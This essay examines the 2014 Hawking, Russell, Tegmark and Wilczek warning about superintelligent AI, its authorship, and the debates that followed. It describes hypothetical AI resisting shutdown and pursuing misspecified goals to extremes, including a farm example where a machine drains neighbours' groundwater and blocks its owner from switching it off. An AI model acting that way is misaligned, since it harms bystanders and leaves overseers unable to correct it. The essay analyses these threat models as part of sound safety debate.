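# The 2014 warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek about superintelligent machines

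## What the article said and how it came to be written

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article about superintelligent machines, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They wrote that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that very few people were doing serious research on which it would be. The article has six paragraphs and fewer than 600 words.

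Hawking directed research in theoretical physics at Cambridge and was known for his work on black holes and quantum gravity. Tegmark and Wilczek were physics professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tegmark was a cosmologist, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. He taught computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the best-selling AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig.

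The film *Transcendence* prompted the article. In it, anti-technology terrorists poison an AI researcher, played by Johnny Depp, and his wife uploads his brain to the internet before he dies. The upload becomes a superintelligent machine, with disastrous results. Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed the film on the radio on 9 May, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), and neither was impressed by its science. Russell found the upload the hardest part to believe, according to The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014), a write-up of the interviews, and Koch remarked that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Nothing in the article depends on uploading, though. It opens with the film and warns readers against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction because Hollywood makes films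 about them.

### Two versions

The Huffington Post published the article as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) on 19 April 2014, during the film's opening weekend in the United States. Bloggers soon copied it. One reproduced the ending in *We should take Skynet seriously*, and another reproduced the whole text in *Beware of Super Machines* (2014). The copies match word for word where they overlap.

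Hawking, Russell and colleagues published the article again in the Independent, a British newspaper, on 1 May. The headline names only Stephen Hawking, followed by a question in quotation marks, "are we taking AI seriously enough?", that does not appear in the text. The other three authors appear lower down, as part of "a group of leading scientists". The Huffington Post had already named only Hawking in the article's original web address, which HackerNoon preserves.

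Apart from British spelling and a new first line (the film was now "playing in cinemas"), these are the main differences.

| Huffington Post, 19 April | Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|
| "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| weapons that choose "their own targets" | weapons that choose "targets" |
| aliens send "a text message" | aliens send "a message" |
| "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
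| "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" | "Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

The argument is the same in both versions, and most of the changes are ordinary newspaper editing, such as giving the Cambridge centre its proper name. Two of the cuts lose some meaning. Without "small", readers can't tell how minor the authors considered the existing institutes. Without the mention of scientists, industrialists and generals, the closing appeal loses its only hint about who already had a duty to act.

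### The argument, step by step

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek move quickly from claim to claim, so it is easy to miss how differently they support each one.

1. AI research is progressing rapidly. The authors point to self-driving cars, a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and put these down to unprecedented investment and a maturing theory. So there are examples here, if no measurements. For the prediction that comes with them, that the coming decades will make these achievements look pale, they offer only the trend.

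2. The benefits could be huge. Here the authors do argue, briefly: everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence could yield a great deal more. They mention the end of war, disease and poverty as things anyone would want. They don't show that a shortage of intelligence is what keeps wars going.

3. Some harms are closer. Militaries are considering weapons that select their own targets, and the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee expect AI to bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" to the economy. For the weapons the authors cite calls for a treaty ban from the United Nations and Human Rights Watch, and for the economy they lean on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*.

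4. Physics sets no limit at the human level. A brain is an arrangement of particles, and no physical law prevents some other arrangement from carrying out more advanced computations. This is the most careful piece of reasoning in the article. It disposes of the idea that human intelligence is a natural ceiling, but it leaves open whether anyone will find the better arrangement, and when.

5. An "explosive transition" is possible, in which machines with superhuman intelligence repeatedly improve their own design. The authors assert this on the strength of a 1965 idea of the statistician I. J. Good, and mention that the novelist Vernor Vinge called the result a "singularity".

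6. In the short term the impact of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". This is the centre of the warning, and it is an assertion. The authors lead up to it with things that "one can imagine": machines that outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders better than people can and develop weapons nobody understands.

7. Hardly anyone is preparing. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, the authors write, people would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", and yet this is "more or less" how they are treating AI. Little serious research, they add, goes on outside a few non-profit institutes. They name four: the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and, in Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They give no count of researchers,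 papers or money, so the neglect claim too is bare assertion.

8. Everyone should therefore ask what they can do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. The authors propose no law or research programme and do not ask anybody to stop building AI. They also take for granted that work done decades ahead would help, which a reader could doubt while accepting everything before it.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

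The article gives the explosive transition only one sentence, but the idea is more important than that suggests. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, began with what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". From then on, the speed of AI progress would depend on the machines rather than on human engineers. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* recounts that in 1993 Vinge applied the term "the Singularity" to this moment.

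Good's argument establishes that the loop exists, but it leaves a gap because it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If each improvement is larger than the last, Good is right. But if each generation of machine improves only half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first improvement (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2), and there is no explosion even though the improvements never stop.

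AI researchers had raised doubts of this sort before 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting at Asilomar, in California, that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft organised when he was president of the field's main professional association. Most participants were sceptical of the intelligence explosion. Nobody knew whether intelligence had an upper limit, whether a machine could skip the slow process of learning from experience, or whether software could rewrite itself thoroughly without breaking. But David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, was not willing to call the world 99 per cent safe for fifty years, because he said that felt like hubris.

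The article's wording is a bit odd. Hawking and his co-authors are more cautious than Good, who thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow; they call it possible and say that machines "could" improve themselves. Yet they write that Good "realized" this in 1965, which implies that it was a fact, when he had offered a conjecture with a good argument for part of it.

They also leave out Good's most relevant remark, a condition he attached to his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an early statement of what researchers now call the control problem, or how people could keep a machine more capable than themselves acting as they intend. Good also thought it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and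 added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. The four authors opened their article with a similar point half a century later.

### The missing reason

The article does not explain why a superintelligence would be hard to control, or address the belief that people will simply switch off a misbehaving machine. Early critics complained that it offered authority instead of argument.

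Russell expanded on the warning in the May interviews that The World wrote up. He said that once a machine is intelligent enough to improve its own software and hardware, it "rapidly goes far beyond human comprehension", and that people would find it very difficult to predict what such a system would do. He compared the situation with nuclear physics, where a chain reaction is useful only if somebody controls it. These remarks still mostly restate the worry. Russell explains the mechanism behind it in a set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

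There he describes the danger as AI that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. The AI need not be malicious. Whatever its goal, even an innocent one such as calculating pi or making paper clips, a very capable system is more likely to reach it if it continues to exist, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires more computers and money. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed that reason into it. Careful instructions may not help, because if the designers leave some human value out of the goal, the machine's best plan often pushes that value to an extreme. People would also have to guarantee the behaviour of a system that thinks further ahead than they do and can rewrite itself.

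One can dispute each of these points, but together they form an argument, and the article had room for a couple of sentences of it. The slides are undated and quote a magazine article from 2014, so Russell may not have worked all of this out by April.

The article gives no probability for either outcome, and no date. The closest it comes to a forecast is its comparison with aliens who say they will arrive "in a few decades". Readers may easily infer that superintelligence is a few decades off, although the article never claims this directly. Russell is more explicit in his slides. He notes that few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, but argues that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, so even a modest chance in the medium term is reason enough to start work.

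### Who wrote it

Headlines credited the article to Hawking, but the evidence suggests that Tegmark organised it and that some of its best lines came from Russell.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) writes that he made a New Year's resolution for 2014 not to complain about anything without considering what he could do about it himself. He says that he, his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and a few others set up the Future of Life Institute and held regular brainstorming meetings at the couple's house with students, professors and other local thinkers. The top-rated ideas became projects, the first of which was the article. A Washington Post report reprinted in The Week gives Tegmark a larger role, stating that he "put together" the piece and lined up the three co-authors. "Put together" could mean that he drafted the article or that he organized it. In May 2014, at least one reader guessed that Tegmark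 had this larger role because the article resembled an earlier text of his in content and style.

Russell's contribution is easier to trace. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), recalls a talk he gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people without scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

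- everyone dies, in an asteroid impact, say, or a pandemic
- everyone lives forever
- people invent faster-than-light travel
- a superior alien civilisation visits
- people invent superintelligent AI

He picked the last, because a superintelligence could help people avoid the catastrophes and achieve the rest, if they were possible. Then he asked the audience to imagine a message from aliens due to arrive in thirty to fifty years, and compared the pandemonium that would follow with the underwhelming response to AI. He ended by saying that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Both the alien message and that closing line appeared in the article five months later.

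This is Russell's recollection, published more than five years after the talk, but other material fits it. The BBC's description of his 2021 Reith lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, attributes the line to Russell and Hawking. The slides present the alien message as an exchange of emails, in which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. They also contain the phrases "industry arms race" and "solid theoretical foundations", which sound much like the article's second paragraph. Since the slides may be later than the article, those two phrases could have originated in either. By his account, Russell used the alien message and the "biggest event" line first. Neither he nor Tegmark describes what Hawking or Wilczek contributed.

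The authors were also close to the institutes they singled out for serious work. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre (CSER), as Moss (2014) mentioned in a university notice that May, and CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* promoted the article as the work of its advisers. Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* describes Hawking as a "long-time collaborator". The notes on the authors in both newspapers list professorships, books and prizes, but none of these ties. Readers would have wanted to know about them, although they have no bearing on whether the neglect claim was true, and people who worried about superintelligence in 2014 had few other places to go. The Future of Life Institute had barely begun. Tegmark and his co-founders celebrated its incorporation on 23 May,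 five weeks after the Huffington Post had printed its name.

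## The first replies, 2014 to early 2015

The article drew little notice at first, as The Atlantic observed in May 2014. Coverage increased after the Independent ran its version on 1 May, and most headlines attributed the warning to Hawking alone.

On 3 May the news agency UPI carried Haynes's *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*. Two days later, Alex (2014) called the joint article "his op-ed" in *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which the article names, credited it to Hawking alone. Two exceptions were Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* and the notice from CSER, which named all four.

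Some of the reports also changed the message. The authors had written that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. The headline of The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'* applied that phrase to AI itself. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said that computers more powerful than the brain were likely in "the coming decades", a forecast the authors never made. HuffPost's *Must We Worry About Artificial Intelligence?* asked whether everyone should be scared because one "celebrity scientist" was. With Russell overlooked, the warning looked like a physicist's anxiety about somebody else's field, and some critics treated it that way in their replies.

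### Authority without argument

Some of the early complaints came from people who already agreed with the article. On a web forum whose members had worried about superintelligence for years, one reader wrote that the article contained little argument and would not have changed their mind. Another called it an argument from authority, but asked what else could fit into six paragraphs for the Huffington Post's audience. A third gave little weight to the physicists because they were well outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's name.

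That is a sensible way to read the signatures. A Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force does little to qualify someone to judge whether software can improve itself, whereas Russell had written the field's textbook. Still, an expert's word counts for less if most colleagues disagree, and Russell knew that many did. He discussed this with the charity evaluator GiveWell seven weeks before the article appeared (*A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, called "The Big Picture", had left him with the impression that most people in AI had no interest in its long-term effects. He thought some colleagues regarded the subject as science fiction, or heard talk of risk as an attack on their field. He also thought they had more pressing problems to work on and no technical framework for studying this one. All of that may be true,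 and it would explain why experts stayed silent without having found a flaw in the worry, but people in a minority tend to say such things about the majority.

Russell's slides are undated, but the GiveWell notes show that by February he was already saying that nobody knew how to write down a goal for a machine without risking unacceptable decisions. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paper clips. So when the article came out, Russell, at least, already knew the argument that forum readers found missing from it.

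### Would a superintelligence be benevolent?

Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous blogger who expected everything to be free by 2045, thought the problem was fear of AI. On 10 May the blogger published "The Hawking Fallacy", which proposed naming the irrational fear of AI after Hawking as a lasting warning against prejudice.

The blogger had laid out the reasoning in March, before the article appeared, in *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk* (2014). The blogger argued that all minds above a certain level of intelligence share one universal logic, which lets them examine their own purposes. A machine ordered to make paper clips would therefore see that making them endlessly is "idiotic". On this view, conflict comes from scarcity, and the universe has more than enough for everyone, so a rational machine would have no reason to fight people. The only real danger would come from people who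 restrict AI out of fear, because a restricted mind may rebel.

Cameron (2014) replied on 19 May in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*. She found the idea of a friendly superintelligence appealing, but pointed out that hoping for it doesn't alter what might happen. She also denied that the authors were afraid of something they didn't understand. Hawking had given a lecture in which he imagined humanity's AI "children" colonising the galaxy. Cameron read the warning as being about the people developing AI, whose business was often war or finance, and about countries with a poor record of keeping technology out of the wrong hands.

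This is a good defence of Hawking, but it mostly concerns who controls AI, which the authors treated as the short-term question. It hardly addresses Singularity Utopia's mistake of inferring benevolence from intelligence. Making endless paper clips seems idiotic to people because they want other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the general point in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He started from David Hume's 1739 observation of a gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. Similarly, an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not. A machine could learn every fact about the world, including the fact that people find its project absurd, and still have no reason to drop it.

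Defining intelligence to include good sense about what is worth doing would make a superintelligence benevolent by definition. But the builders of a very capable machine would not know whether it was intelligent in that sense.

Richard Loosemore of Wells College made a more careful version of this argument, in which an intelligent system with a dangerous design flaw would detect the contradiction and modify itself to become safe. He has a point, because a machine that understood people well would notice when its instructions didn't match what its designers meant. But it would correct the mismatch only if it already had the goal of doing what they meant, and somebody would have to give it that goal.

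The claim about scarcity has a similar flaw. Whether resources are plentiful depends on a machine's goal, and no amount is enough if the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. On rebellion, Singularity Utopia assumed that an AI would resent captivity as a person does, which doesn't follow from any universal logic.

The blogger's best argument was against delaying advanced AI, though Hawking and his co-authors hadn't asked for a delay. Old age kills roughly 100,000 people a day, so if advanced AI could cure ageing, holding it up for a year would lead to some 36 million deaths. That is half of one per cent of the about 7.2 billion people alive in 2014. Even if the cure were certain, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

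### What Bishop, Dowe and Littman were answering

Academics were objecting too by the winter, but there were now other statements for them to respond to. On 2 December 2014 Hawking told the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a quotation whose origin Snopes later confirmed. He added that AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, with their slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

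The lines that critics quoted from Hawking's interview are much blunter than the article. In the article, the transition was only possible, the result might be the best thing ever to happen, and people might learn to avoid the risks. In the quoted lines, Hawking says "could" once and then describes what would follow.

Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, replied to the interview in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* and more fully in the chapter *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He thought computers would never reproduce all of the human mind, for three reasons.

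- They lack understanding. In John Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for handling the characters and produces perfect replies. He understands none of it, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.
- They lack consciousness. Bishop argues that, over a limited stretch of time, one can match the successive states of a program to the states of any physical object, such as a rock. If running the program produced experience, the rock would have the same experience, and so would everything else. He rejects that conclusion, and machine consciousness with it.
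- They lack mathematical insight. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their insight is not a computation.

Of these arguments, only Penrose's would limit what machines can do. The Chinese room argument assumes that the room's replies are perfect, and a machine could outsmart financial markets without experiencing anything. The well-known weakness of Penrose's argument is that a mathematician can be sure of the Gödel statement only by knowing that the system is consistent, and it is far from clear that people could know this about a system as complicated as their own reasoning. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked such arguments at length.

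In the chapter he also asked a better question, which was why a robot that cannot form its own goals would try to subjugate anyone unless an engineer had programmed it to. Russell had already answered that question in November 2014.

Despite all this, Bishop thought Hawking was right that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He worried about autonomous weapons, which he considered dangerous because they are stupid. In April 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, pushed the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. He feared that armed robots on the border between North and South Korea could escalate in a similar way.

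David Dowe also replied to the interview, in The Conversation, but he shared Hawking's concern and traced it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In 1967 Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, yet he wanted a large number of people to think hard about the dangers before they arose. He expected the machines to arrive suddenly, perhaps only a month after a time when nobody had any serious experience with them. If he was right, people cannot wait until the machines are close to start preparing. Dowe added that people were already handing responsibility to computers, and that a system could go out of control through ordinary errors and be so fast that people struggled to turn it off.

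Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, published the op-ed *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* on 28 January 2015. He was responding to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had released that month and to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, not to the 2014 warning. He accepted that computers were quickly becoming more capable, but disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he said "demonstrably violates" what is known about computing.

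Littman argued that faster chips cost exponentially more to produce and that physics limits the speed of a transistor. He also argued that many problems associated with intelligence are "NP-complete", which means roughly that a solution is easy to check but nobody has a fast method that always finds one. His example, factoring large numbers, was a bad one, because nobody has shown that it belongs to that class. More importantly, he conceded that people get around such problems by "cheating" with simplified models of the world. A machine could do the same, perhaps better than people do.

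His point about production costs is stronger. A machine that designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it, which could slow every round of improvement. Manufacturing is less of an obstacle for a machine that improves its software on the hardware it already has.

Journalists soon ran the different statements together. Scientific American quoted the BBC line and explained that Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all been responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. But Bishop was disputing a prediction that machines would supersede people, and the article needs only a possibility worth preparing for. Littman did dispute the article's claim about an intelligence explosion. He also called it "simply untrue" that AI researchers were asleep at the wheel, which comes close to denying the article's claim that the problem was neglected, though he cited no research on the long-term problem.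 He welcomed discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial". Readers who treat the statements as one will wrongly conclude that Bishop and Littman refuted the article, and may count Dowe on their side.

### A distraction from real problems

Other critics objected mainly that worrying about superintelligence drew attention away from other problems. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) asked readers to imagine that faster-than-light travel might be invented within a century, along with all the nightmares that could follow. Winfield argued that they would end up wanting to ban the research and forgetting about climate change. Andrew Ng later made a similar complaint, comparing the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

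The comparison with faster-than-light travel is unfair in one respect, because known physics offers no way to exceed the speed of light, whereas human brains show that matter can be intelligent. Companies were also spending billions on building intelligent machines. But Winfield is right that a story being frightening is not evidence that it is probable.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded in November to news reports about Hawking and Musk. A computer scientist, he thought talk of superior machines had become a kind of religion that hid the people who did the work. For example, translation software depends on examples from millions of human translators, who receive nothing for them. He also imagined cheap assassination drones, and argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI sends them out, because the drones cause the harm and society has to control them either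 way.

That seems right for an AI about as capable as the teenagers, but a superintelligence might not need drones. Hawking and his co-authors had imagined machines that manipulate leaders better than people can, and no society can lock away everything that a persuasive machine might use. Lanier also took Hawking and Musk to be saying that AI must be stopped, which Hawking and his co-authors had not said.

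### The missing step

Russell replied to Lanier's essay with a comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine". He wrote that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of obtaining energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. One such story is a reason to distrust a confident "never", but it doesn't show that AI is close, since plenty of things that experts call impossible stay impossible. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reported that Russell thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of AI ending the world was enough, and that nobody had to prove it would happen.

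Russell then gave the argument that was in his slides but not in the article: a very capable machine pursues the objective people gave it, which may omit something they care about. In a 2015 answer for Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." The argument does not require the machine to be conscious.

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and the owner tells it to maximize the harvest. Each unit on the fields yields a tonne of crops. Until now, 60 units have gone to the farm and 40 to the river. A weak program that can only adjust the old practice might give the farm 62, and everyone would be pleased. A very capable one will find the maximum, which is 100 units for the farm and none for the river. The owner cares about the river, but the objective doesn't include it, and each unit left there reduces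 the harvest by a tonne.

The owner could add a rule that 40 units must stay in the river. The best plan might then be to drain the groundwater under the neighbours' land, which nobody thought to protect. If the owner would shut off the pumps after finding out, a machine that can foresee the shutdown will get a larger harvest by preventing it.

Russell's general rule was that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, and the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values. In the first version of the farm, *n* is 2 (water for the fields and water for the river) and *k* is 1. The variables left out of the objective do not always go to extremes. The river runs dry because it competes with the fields for the same water, and if the river had its own supply, the machine would have no reason to touch it.

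All of this had been argued before November 2014. When Singularity Utopia wrote to CSER in February 2014, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed its academic projects, recommended Steve Omohundro's earlier paper on "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's forthcoming book. *Superintelligence*, published that July, made much the same case, including the point in Russell's slides about survival and resources.

The argument answers Bishop's question about goals, since the machine on the farm never forms one of its own. It also answers Singularity Utopia, because the machine could understand that people like rivers. Engineers can test today's farm software and correct its mistakes, but that approach runs into trouble once a machine is capable enough to anticipate the corrections. Russell had told GiveWell that rewarding a machine for good behaviour doesn't help much either, because somebody still has to define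 when the reward comes. The argument doesn't answer Littman's objection, because it assumes a very capable machine without showing that anyone can build one.

Russell proposed changing the field's aim from intelligence alone to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He expected this to become a normal part of AI, much as containment is in nuclear fusion research. Readers objected that people's values conflict, and that nobody can prove a theorem about something that has no mathematical definition.

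### Who had not replied

Littman wrote that AI researchers and computer scientists were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but he gave no count. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, listed researchers who had gone on record as concerned, including Russell. Both could be right, because a field of thousands can easily include a dozen people on either side. The published replies show which objections people raised, but they are a poor guide to what most researchers thought. Most published nothing on the subject, so finding out their views meant asking them. By Russell's account, even those who were worried had reasons to keep quiet, and those who found the question silly had little reason to write about it.

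## The alien message against overpopulation on Mars

Much of the later argument about when to start preparing for superintelligence relied on two comparisons. Stuart Russell compared superintelligence to aliens who have announced when they will arrive. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared work on preventing harmful AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Each comparison makes the other side look silly, which helps explain why people repeated them, but it isn't clear that they contradict each other.

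### Where the alien message came from

The alien message came a little later than the rest of Russell's material. In August 2013 he chaired a panel in Beijing at IJCAI, a large AI conference. His slides for the panel, *The Future of AI*, already described success as the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last, three months before his Dulwich talk. They also mention an "industrial and military AI race", much like the article's "IT arms race", but no aliens. Russell probably thought of the aliens that autumn, when he needed a completely nontechnical way to explain the subject to his Dulwich audience.

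The panel is also some evidence of how researchers felt. It took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talk, and the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. Bryson (2013), one of the panellists, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the hall was completely full, fuller than for many of the main lectures. That doesn't fit well with Russell's impression that most people in AI had no interest in its long-term effects, although attending a 90-minute panel doesn't require much interest.

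At Dulwich, Russell brought up aliens in a list of candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, which included both an alien visit and superintelligent AI. He recalls adding that AI was much more likely to arrive and that, "unlike aliens", people had some say over it. Hawking and his co-authors left out both remarks. They also changed his "thirty to fifty years" to "a few decades" and added the joke about leaving the lights on.

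The version with emails came later. Russell's undated slides, in which the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice, have the same title as a talk he was scheduled to give on 3 January 2015, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). If he showed these slides that day, they came more than eight months after the article and can't have been a source for it.

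The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris appears in the conference's group photograph, so he may have heard the comparison there. He made it famous in a TED talk in June 2016.

### What Ng said about Mars

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, a reporter for the website Fusion asked him about warnings from people such as Hawking and Elon Musk. Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and others were building to software that would "turn evil" (*The case against killer robots*, Splinter).

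The reporter asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, citing machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese systems had processed far more translated text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. This is a good reason to think something was missing in 2015, but it doesn't show how long the missing part will take to find. The reporter pointed out that Ng hadn't answered his question.

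Ng used overpopulation on Mars to explain why he didn't work on the risk himself. People might colonise Mars hundreds of years from now, he said, and overpopulation and pollution might then be killing them. If somebody asked how he could fail to care about those deaths, his answer would be that it's "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought harmful AI might also be hundreds or even thousands of years off, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more about jobs, because he thought AI might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

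He gave a shorter version at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He added that he didn't object to committees studying the question, but didn't want to be on one.

The short version of Ng's remark is catchier, but it leaves out his best reason, which he gave in 2015, that he could see no useful work to do. Anyone who hears only the short version will think his only point was that the danger was absurdly remote.

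Readers on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about which of these Ng meant, and the interview supports both readings. OphilaDros had posted it there, and the post is now called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One reader thought Ng had only said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and hadn't dismissed it. The reader thought even someone who had looked into the problem could accurately say this. Another replied that working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd, so the comparison implied that worrying about AI was absurd too.

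### Harris puts the two together

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris attributed the Mars line only to "one researcher". He also changed the pointless worry from killer robots to "AI safety". He called the line Silicon Valley's way of telling people not to worry their pretty little heads.

He objected that the time horizon is a "total non sequitur". He argued that if intelligence is a matter of processing information and people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build a superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to do that safely. He then told the story of the alien message, in which aliens say they will arrive in 50 years and tell people to "Get ready", and said that people would feel more urgency about that than they do about AI.

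Harris's "non sequitur" is too strong. If superintelligence were certainly 500 years away and preparation took 30, people could safely wait more than four centuries before starting. The time remaining matters a great deal, but only relative to the time preparation takes. Harris was also answering a milder claim than Ng's. He pictured researchers who say superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, whereas Ng had said hundreds or thousands.

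By October the talk was on the Future of Life Institute's website. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, published there, Davey (2016) repeated Harris's remark that 50 years isn't much time for such a challenge.

### Distance and tractability

Ng made two claims that people should judge separately. The first is that harmful AI may be hundreds of years away. The second is about how much today's work can reduce the problem. Ng combined them by giving that long timeline as his reason for not knowing what to do.

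Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year from 20 to 100 years ahead, and that preparing for it takes 30 years. If people start now, they will be ready in year 30, and they will be late only if superintelligence arrives between years 20 and 30. That is 10 of the 80 possible years, or 12.5%. If they wait 20 years, they will be ready in year 50 and late in 30 of the 80 years, or 37.5%. Waiting triples the risk of being late, even though the average arrival date is 60 years away.

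The alien message illustrates how a danger can be decades away and still require work today, because the work takes decades too. But the comparison provides no evidence about when superintelligence will come, so someone who is certain that it's centuries away can accept Russell's argument about aliens and still put off the work.

Few people could be that certain, and Ng, who said "maybe" and "I don't know", wasn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he is right about the centuries and a 10% chance that the 20-to-100-year range is correct. The chance of being late is then 1.25% for people who start now and 3.75% for people who wait 20 years. If being late could mean the end of humanity, reducing the chance of it by 2.5 percentage points would be well worth some researchers' time.

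The alien message doesn't address Ng's point, which is about tractability. Suppose that work in the first 20 years achieves nothing because nobody knows what the machines will look like. Useful preparation then starts in year 20, and the chance of being late is 37.5%, whether or not anyone worked on the problem earlier. People who received such a message would be frantic even if they could do nothing, so their panic is not evidence that early work would help.

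When the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, argued for starting early, he treated the claim that useful research is possible now as a separate premise. *SSC Discussion*, a forum thread about his essay, lists it fourth. The first three premises lead from human-level AI to a world whose survival depends on machines with the right goals. The alien message can make those three vivid, but the fourth needs its own evidence.

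### Is early work any use?

The best case for waiting came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who took the risk as seriously as the article did. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in July 2014, he argued that people are nearsighted about time. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer, he wrote, might then discover that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

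In the invented example, if a year of early work counts for only a tenth of a year, 20 early years save two years of preparation, so people are ready in year 48 instead of year 50.

| How much the first 20 years of work count | Chance of being late if people start now | Chance if they wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| One tenth | 35% | 37.5% |
| Nothing | 37.5% | 37.5% |

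Still, Ord thought some kinds of work were more useful if done early, such as choosing a direction, training people and persuading others to join. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason. He also allowed for a little early research to find out whether the risk was credible and to earn academic respect for the subject.

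By this standard, the 2014 article was itself sensible early work. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek didn't need to know how a superintelligence would work to get other people to think about one.

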